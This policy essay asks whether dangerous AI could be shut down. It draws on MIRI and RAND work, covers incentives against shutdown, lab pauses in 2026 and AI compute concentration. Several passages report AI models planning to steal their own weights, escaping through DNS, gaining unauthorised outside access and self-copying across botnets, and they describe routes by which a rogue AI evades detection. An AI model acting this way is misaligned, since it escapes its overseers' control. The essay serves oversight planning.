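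If the owner cannot or will not act, someone else has to, most likely a government. Having the legal authority to act would not mean it could find the machines. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list what authorities would need. Their main aim is a planned halt to dangerous development, but they note that many of the same measures would help in an emergency. They rate the readiness of the technology for each measure as high (no technical obstacle remains), medium (it needs significant work) or low (not even a working prototype exists).

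| Purpose | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Locating chips | Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Locating chips | Gather AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Locating chips | Build chips whose location authorities can check remotely | Low |
| Tracking and limiting use | Monitor or restrict chips at the data centre | High |
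| Tracking and limiting use | Build monitoring or limits into the chips | Low |
| Tracking and limiting use | Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |
| Limiting spread | Give only selected users controlled access to a model | High |
| Limiting spread | Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Limiting spread | Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

The measures with high readiness depend on cooperation or on inspectors having physical access. Controls at the data centre could include switches that disable the chips, limits on how chips connect to one another, and external measurements that indicate what kind of job they are running. These would be enough for a large, registered site. Dealing with smuggled chips in an unmarked warehouse requires something like remote location checks, which nobody has yet built to the required standard.

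A grade of "high" also does not mean that governments have put a measure in place. Barnett and colleagues urge governments to start tracking chips internationally soon, because the job gets harder the longer they wait. In an emergency, a government with an up-to-date register could go straight to the right buildings. Without one, it would first have to ask chip sellers where their products went, and some buyers will have resold them.

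Gathering the chips in fewer places would make them easier to find but also give more power to whoever runs those places. If the sites were in several countries, no single government would have the authority to close them all. The governments would have to act at about the same time, because a model still running at one site could be copied back to the others.

### Copies on machines nobody has located

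An AI system is hardest to stop when copies are running on machines that nobody has identified. A thief might have put them there, or the model might have copied itself. (A model that its developer has lawfully published raises a different problem, because many people are entitled to run it.) In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

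The location of the copies matters more than their number. Barnett and colleagues describe a hopeful scenario in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find and switch off. In the worse scenario, many copies run on home computers or across a botnet, a network of machines that someone secretly controls. Investigators could try to trace the system through its IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, and tools that recognise AI-written text might also help. But a trail may lead to the laptop of someone who has no idea anything is wrong, and Barnett and colleagues accept that finding every copy could be impossible.

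While the search goes on, other people can make it harder for the system to spread or acquire resources. Cloud companies, financial services and websites for hiring freelancers could demand proof that a customer is a real, identified person. Software companies could fix security holes before a rogue system finds them, and governments could urge the public not to help it. These measures can be taken without knowing where the copies are, but they require many businesses to cooperate, and one careless cloud company could give the system somewhere to run.

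Governments would also have to recognise what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players, acting as the US president's senior national security advisers, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack launched by rogue AI agents. The players disagreed on whom to blame, and one of the main lessons was the need to establish who was responsible. An exercise cannot show how real officials would behave, but the difficulty is plausible because code from a rogue AI may look the same as code that a hostile state has written with AI. Officials who suspect a foreign government may threaten or retaliate against the country whose help they need to shut down the machines.

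Vermeer considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper covers only technical measures that might work globally and that the United States could take quickly on its own. It leaves out cutting power to individual data centres because that is too local, and bombing power stations or computing sites because that is too difficult to do globally.

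The most violent of the three options is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce that tenfold, to 50 volts. Large data centres may well be built in ways that protect the electronics inside. Power lines are more exposed because long cables collect more of the pulse.

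A single weapon would also cover less ground than people might expect. Its pulse would exceed 75 percent of maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland or Cuba. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Aiming only at known data centres would take fewer weapons, but people would first have to know where the system is running.

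Vermeer finds that the effect on AI is highly uncertain and that the damage to everyone else would be enormous. People could lose the electricity and communications they need to fight the system, while it recovers from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. The paper concludes that the option is highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

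Shutting down the internet would do less physical harm, but is also very hard. A government could interfere with the instructions that direct traffic between networks, disrupt DNS, or disconnect cables and other equipment. Any of these could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so Vermeer thinks a shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective. A copy that already had its own chips and electricity could also keep running offline. A shutdown would also severely disrupt services people depend on.

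The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with it for computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and attack it. This would be more precise than a nuclear explosion or a worldwide internet blackout, but it is speculative. Nobody knows whether these programs could beat a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of them too.

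None of the three is therefore a reliable way to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and Vermeer argues that governments should plan together before a crisis and put prevention first. This finding concerns what one country could do at short notice in an extreme scenario. It is little evidence of whether many countries could work together more slowly to find and disconnect machines one data centre at a time. Such an effort would have a better chance if the system could not be dangerous without data centres.

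### How far the comparison with computer viruses holds

People who doubt that a rogue AI could be stopped often compare it to a computer virus. The closest comparison is a worm, a harmful program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. Worms are very hard to eliminate. Conficker, which began spreading in 2008, was still being found on computers more than a decade later.

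Worms manage this partly because they are tiny and run on almost anything. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long, reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes. A 671-gigabyte model is nearly two billion times larger and would take about 15 hours to send over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

Running it is a bigger obstacle. A powerful graphics card for gaming might have 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 21 of them just to hold the weights. A rogue system could split the model among 21 hijacked home computers, but each word, or part of a word, would have to pass through all of them in turn. If every step between computers took a twentieth of a second, the system would produce about one word a second, before counting the time for the calculations. It could make up for some of the lost speed by working on many texts at once, but it would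 still be slow to react and would stall whenever somebody turned off one of the computers.

A rogue copy of a large model would therefore do much better in a data centre. It would have to rent chips with money it had earned or stolen, or hide among the computing jobs of a company it had hacked. Either would leave traces. A server with eight AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, as much as several homes, and somebody pays for the electricity. Cloud companies can also see who is using their most expensive machines. As long as powerful models need such hardware, stopping a rogue copy, the hardest case, would partly mean searching data centres, where people are best able to shut a system down.

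This limit is weakening. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would give a rogue system more places to hide. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and distillation can pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that needs 21 gaming cards today would fit on a single card in less than five years.

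The strongest models of that time would probably still need a data centre, because developers use efficiency gains to build more capable systems. How long the need for hardware limits a rogue AI therefore depends on what makes it dangerous. Scarce hardware may hold it back for a long time if it has to outwit defenders who have better models and far more chips. But if a fixed level of ability is enough, for example to guide someone through making a biological weapon, hardware stops being a barrier once a model at that level runs on an ordinary computer.

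The comparison with worms also understates one danger. A worm spreads through the security holes its author chose, so fixing those holes stops it from infecting new machines. An AI agent could look for new ones, as OpenAI's models did when they turned a service for managing software packages into a way onto the internet. On the other hand, Conficker survived for a long time without being a lasting catastrophe. Defenders cut off most of what it could do without finding every copy, and they might contain a rogue AI in the same way if the remaining copies had too little computing power to do much.

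Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can leave personal computers out of any monitoring scheme, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous ones need very little computing power. In either case, authorities would have to monitor hundreds of millions of privately owned machines, using technology that does not yet exist even as a prototype.

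## Would those in charge choose to stop it?

A company that hosts its own model can stop it in under a minute, but only after somebody decides to. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a question from UK Foreign Office officials about whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. It describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Four limit what people can do: the system gains power too fast for anyone to react, has no single point of failure, defends itself, or keeps spreading. The other two affect whether people try, because they may not notice the danger or may depend on the system too much to give it up.

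### What users would lose

An AI system, like a bank, can become "too big to fail" if too much else depends on it. Suppose a hospital group lets a model schedule its operations, and after two years nobody on the staff remembers how to do it by hand. If the model starts behaving strangely, switching it off means cancelling operations that day, while the danger of leaving it on is uncertain. Patients, surgeons and managers all have a reason to object. A shutdown requires agreement, and *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that societies struggle to agree even on energy and the climate, where the risks are clearer. The hospital group could make the decision easier by planning for a shutdown, for instance by keeping staff who can do the scheduling themselves.

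The post also predicts that emotional attachment may cause as much resistance as economic need. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 supports this prediction. The company removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and users complained that they had lost a familiar writing partner, routines they had built around the model and, in some cases, something like a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, even though they already had GPT-5, which was generally more capable. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

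Anthropic made a more drastic withdrawal in 2026, when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which are government limits on sending technology abroad (Fortune, 2026). Businesses that had built software on either model had to switch to another or wait. A company can therefore take down a leading model for weeks when the law requires it. But customers could still use other companies' models, and they would have far fewer alternatives if every frontier model went down at once.

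### What the owner would lose

A dangerous system might keep running for a simpler reason, which is that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams, according to *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shareholders can add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that some Anthropic investors had already wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe, though another considered the company's warnings credible.

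Lost revenue distorts the decision most when other people would bear the harm. Suppose shutting a model down for a day costs its owner $30 million in sales, and leaving it on risks an accident that would do $3 billion of damage. If the owner counts all the damage, a shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 1 percent. If the owner expects to pay for only a tenth of it, a shutdown makes financial sense only above 10 percent.

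Halting development, by contrast, leaves existing models on sale, so the owner loses later income rather than current income. It may even help current sales, because a company short of computing power could use some of the chips freed by a paused training run to serve customers. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its newest model was straining its supply of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The greater drawback of a halt for the owner is that competitors may get ahead.

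### What a rival would gain

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so even people near the top of these companies wanted outside help to slow down.

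They did not ask for a pause itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that an earlier open letter, in March 2023, had called for an immediate six-month pause, and that none followed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

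Imagine two developers, A and B, who share a market worth 10 points. If both pause or both continue, each gets 5. If only one continues, it takes 9 and leaves the other with 1. Continuing also creates a risk of disaster, which harms both developers equally. The risk costs each of them 4 points if both continue and 3 if only one does, since a single developer is enough to cause a disaster. A's result comes first in each pair:

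| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by pausing too and 6 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B. Each ends up with 1, although each would have got 5 if both had paused.

A law can change this by fining any developer that continues. Suppose the fine is 4 points and inspectors catch half of the violations, so continuing lowers a developer's score by 2 points on average. If B pauses, A now gets 5 by pausing and 4 by continuing, so a joint pause can last. But if A expects B to continue, A still prefers to continue, because continuing gives −1 and pausing gives −2. Doubling the fine to 8 makes pausing better for A whatever B does, because continuing then gives A 2 points if B pauses and −3 if B continues.

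Verification can help even without a fine, because each developer can then agree to pause for as long as the other does. Suppose the table shows the points for one month, the pause is meant to last a year, and a developer needs two months to discover that its rival has restarted. A developer that cheats by restarting at once gets 6 points a month for two months, then 1 point a month for the remaining ten because its rival has restarted too. Its total is 22 points, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. If its rival never detected the cheating, it would get 72.

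This works less well near the end of the year, when a cheat can finish before the rival finds out. The table also leaves out any lasting head start from two months of secret work. Combining verification with penalties would be stronger, and OpenAI has endorsed something similar. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies and for government measures that shift incentives and make monitoring easier.

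Real developers may also disagree about the risk, because each can believe that AI is safer in its own hands. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the example of a developer who sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and 60 percent if somebody else does. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Two rivals could both keep building for this reason, even though at most one of them can be right about being the safer developer.

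Competition can also favour caution, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If a pause also attracted staff or customers, the company that paused would lose less than in the table. In the example, A would pause while B continued only if this benefit were worth more than 3 points. Amodei does not rely on this effect to stop the race, and he considers a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

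### Warnings that are hard to interpret

A company willing to stop still has to recognise when it should. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights explained each incident away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to matter. Either explanation can be correct, but both will still sound plausible when a more capable model does the same thing. A company that accepts them every time therefore has no clear point at which to stop.

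More observation doesn't fully solve the problem. As *Can't we just unplug it?* explains, researchers understand too little of what happens inside large models to detect their aims, and nobody can guarantee how a system will behave just by watching what it has done so far. In the earlier example, the decision depended on whether the chance of an accident was 1 percent or 10 percent, and the evidence about a new model may not be good enough to tell the two apart.

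In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic responded to warning signs in different ways. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. A week later Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both decisions may have been reasonable.

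Companies can handle ambiguous warnings by deciding in advance what to do when nobody is sure. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm is one example. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. OpenAI acted even though it had only failed to rule out that a model had reached that level, which is evidence against the claim that companies always explain warnings away.

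### The pauses of 2026

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company planned to release. During the pause, it tested its research systems for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

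OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent reached an outside chatbot through the DNS connection. OpenAI says this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's newest models. The company also decided to abandon the training run where this happened and start a new one with more work on the model's behaviour. The old run had already penalised this kind of escape, so resuming it with the same rewards would have been hard to defend.

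In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
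| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | ChatGPT and access for outside developers |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and existing products |

These were real decisions to stop, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in late September the company also postponed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Anthropic put off general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026). Amodei did not rule out extending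 the training delay beyond January.

OpenAI's August pause is especially hard to explain with the simple two-developer game, because its closest rival had just declined to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Researchers are scarce, and losing them also helps rivals, so continuing would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position too.

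But none of the pauses took a product away from the public. ChatGPT ran normally throughout the September pause, so the companies never had to face objections from dependent users or give up current sales. The pauses are evidence that companies will interrupt research, but much weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a popular model it considered dangerous.

The August pause did not keep Astra from the public for long, either. OpenAI released it in early September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out critical abilities. A few days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI may have added enough safeguards in those weeks to justify the release, but Pachocki, its chief scientist,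 evidently did not think they would be enough for future models.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause involves a real sacrifice. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for the next stage of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. That offers some reassurance, but inspectors who could see the company's training plans could settle the question.

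Even a genuine pause in one activity may do little to slow progress overall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because pretraining is one part of the work and researchers can keep improving methods while they wait. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer. If the better security stopped someone from stealing that model's weights, the delay would have been worth far more than three days.

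Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop stronger models. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect because the wait would recur with each new model. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

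Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The two assessments are compatible, since six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

This suggests that competition limits how long a company will pause alone but doesn't rule out a pause. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and Anthropic's six-week pause, were short enough that neither company was likely to fall far behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would outlast any American lead over China and so probably require an international agreement. No company has tested whether it would continue a pause after a rival had clearly overtaken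 it.

At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui reports that agreement might be difficult. The US government seemed unlikely to impose one. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

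A voluntary pause also becomes less likely to hold with each company that has to join it. If each company had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them kept it would be 81 percent with two companies and about 35 percent with ten.

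## How concentrated is control over frontier AI?

Frontier AI needs models, chips to run them on and factories to make the chips. Different companies lead in each, so the number of firms that control frontier AI depends on which of these are counted.

### The index that competition authorities use

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

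HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

A market split equally among four firms scores 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500 on the index. If one firm has 90 percent, the market scores at least 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100, and 8,200 if a single rival holds the rest. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with nine times its rival's share adds 81 times as much to the index.

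Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal firms. In 2023, they lowered the threshold from 2,500, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The index measures only market shares. As Akimitsu acknowledges, a firm with a large share may have little power to raise prices if newcomers can easily enter the market or its customers are powerful.

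### From chatbots back to chip factories

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, scored the stages of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each score.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
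| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The AI supply chain becomes much more concentrated further from the user. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce the index score of 4,174. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into a working AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. For finished AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86 percent, but that alone would put the index at about 7,400 or higher.

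Further back in the supply chain, countries matter more than firms. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, which gives gallium production a concentration score of 9,804 by country.

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies concentrates on the least concentrated part of the industry. The numbers support this, but companies at different stages of the industry have different kinds of control. If ASML stopped selling its machines, chipmakers would struggle to expand, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to halt the development of stronger models. But ASML could not stop a model already running on installed chips, and it has no say in how a chatbot answers questions, which developers decide. A low concentration score for models would therefore reassure people who worry about who steers AI, if the score were reliable.

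The OpenRouter figure is the least reliable in the table. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, and the figure is a snapshot from a single day, 20 July 2026. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, such as on a phone. Developers who choose a service that makes switching easy probably spread their requests more widely than other customers do.

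Chinese models drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but Chinese firms earn far less from AI than their American rivals. *Leading AI companies*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so people can use them without paying the company that made them.

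If those eight companies were the whole market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 91 percent of the revenue, and the HHI would be at least 4,100. That estimate is too high because it leaves out Google and every other company. But the HHI would stay above 1,800 unless the missing companies together earned more than half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Whether the market for models counts as highly concentrated may therefore depend on whether it is measured by traffic or revenue.

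### Who makes the models, and who makes the best ones

The industry looks even less concentrated when measured by the number of frontier models each organisation produces. Akimitsu reports a concentration index of around 490 for 2025, the same as if about 20 developers each produced an equal number of models.

When Akimitsu groups the same kind of data by the developer's country, the index is far higher, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, released up to July. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce that score, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it to about 4,930.

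The figures for 2025, the last complete year, are firmer. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the data and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040. Two countries clearly dominate the production of frontier models, but this does not mean that two decision-makers do, since American developers compete with one another and none speaks for them all. The country index matters most when governments act, for instance by restricting exports or agreeing on a halt.

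Stanford University's AI Index reports that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. That share is compatible with almost any value of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures concentration by summing the squares of each producer's percentage share. The HHI would be at least 8,100 if one company had made 90 percent of the models, while 90 companies making 1 percent each would add only 90 points in total.

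All of these counts ignore capability, so a firm that releases ten mediocre models looks more important than one that releases a single outstanding model. The Epoch Capabilities Index corrects for this by combining many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this scale by about four months since January 2026. The average gap of 8 points is comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

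The leading AI companies have been ones that keep their model weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software with AI agents, though still in contention.

Public test scores may understate the leaders' advantage, because outsiders can test only the models they can access. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models.

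A four-month lead can be worth a great deal to a company selling the best programming assistant. But if a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, the lead gives a handful of companies sole control of that ability for only four months. After that, anyone with enough hardware can download and run a model that has it.

### Who owns the computing power

Influence over AI is harder to measure than ownership of the chips it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies that own data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers.

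Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The unit compares chips with the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many basic calculations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself.

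By the HHI, the market is not highly concentrated, even though five owners hold 71 percent of it. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points, and Meta's roughly 10 percent contributes 100. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split the remaining 36 percent equally, they would add 432, for a total of about 1,160. An uneven split would raise the total, but not past the 1,800 threshold for high concentration as long as Google remained the largest owner. The index treats the five as rivals, so their combined share would matter more if they acted together.

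Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total in Epoch's original estimate, yet Chinese organisations released almost half of the frontier models in 2025. The estimate left out smuggled chips, which Epoch later allowed for, and capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. But the gap is too large to be explained by measurement error. Developers can evidently produce many "frontier" models with a small share of the world's chips.

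Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership. Its *Methodology* explains that Epoch first estimates how many chips exist, mainly from manufacturers' revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among owners. Epoch assigns all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because they go to many customers.

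Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half among those customers, and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment even though AI was driving that investment up. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13 percent.

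Epoch runs a simulation many times, drawing the uncertain numbers from plausible ranges, and reports the median result. The five companies' share of all compute comes out higher than their share of Nvidia's sales because Epoch also credits Google and Amazon with all their own chips.

When Epoch AI first announced the data in a newsletter, it gave the five a lower share, about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on 15 April 2026 that may explain the difference. The researchers had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by around 5 percent. An error of that size would lower 71 percent to about 68 percent and 63 percent to 60.

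The five may not keep gaining at the same pace. Nvidia reported that they made up slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that its other customers were growing faster. Epoch estimated that the five had accounted for more than 55 percent over the previous year.

### Who decides what the chips do

A company that owns a chip does not necessarily decide what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts these chips under the companies that own them, so two of the most important developers barely appear in its ownership figures.

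The figures also overstate the computing power available to the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and its other services.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving their products.

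| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from electrical capacity, then checked this against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion and the price of renting chips, which gave 1.64 million (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The Anthropic estimate relies partly on a memo about Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI wrote for investors. The memo may be biased, since OpenAI is a competitor. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is uncertain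 how the parent companies divide their chips.

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but companies need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and the five developers were using 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were working, and the five were using just over half. Epoch AI thinks a share below half is more likely. The remaining computing power probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

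The HHI also depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the market is only the five developers, these estimates give OpenAI 28 percent of it and an index of about 2,220, which is highly concentrated. If the market is all working AI compute, taken as 16 million, OpenAI has 11 percent and the five together add only about 325 points to the index. The narrower definition suits the question of who could train the next frontier model, while the broader one suits the question of who could run an existing model.

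Even when chips are counted by who uses them, some are in dispute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. The developer may be unable to move those chips to its own research, because the cloud company operates them. Epoch follows each developer's accounts, so it includes most of this compute for Anthropic and excludes it for OpenAI. Whether this compute is included can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

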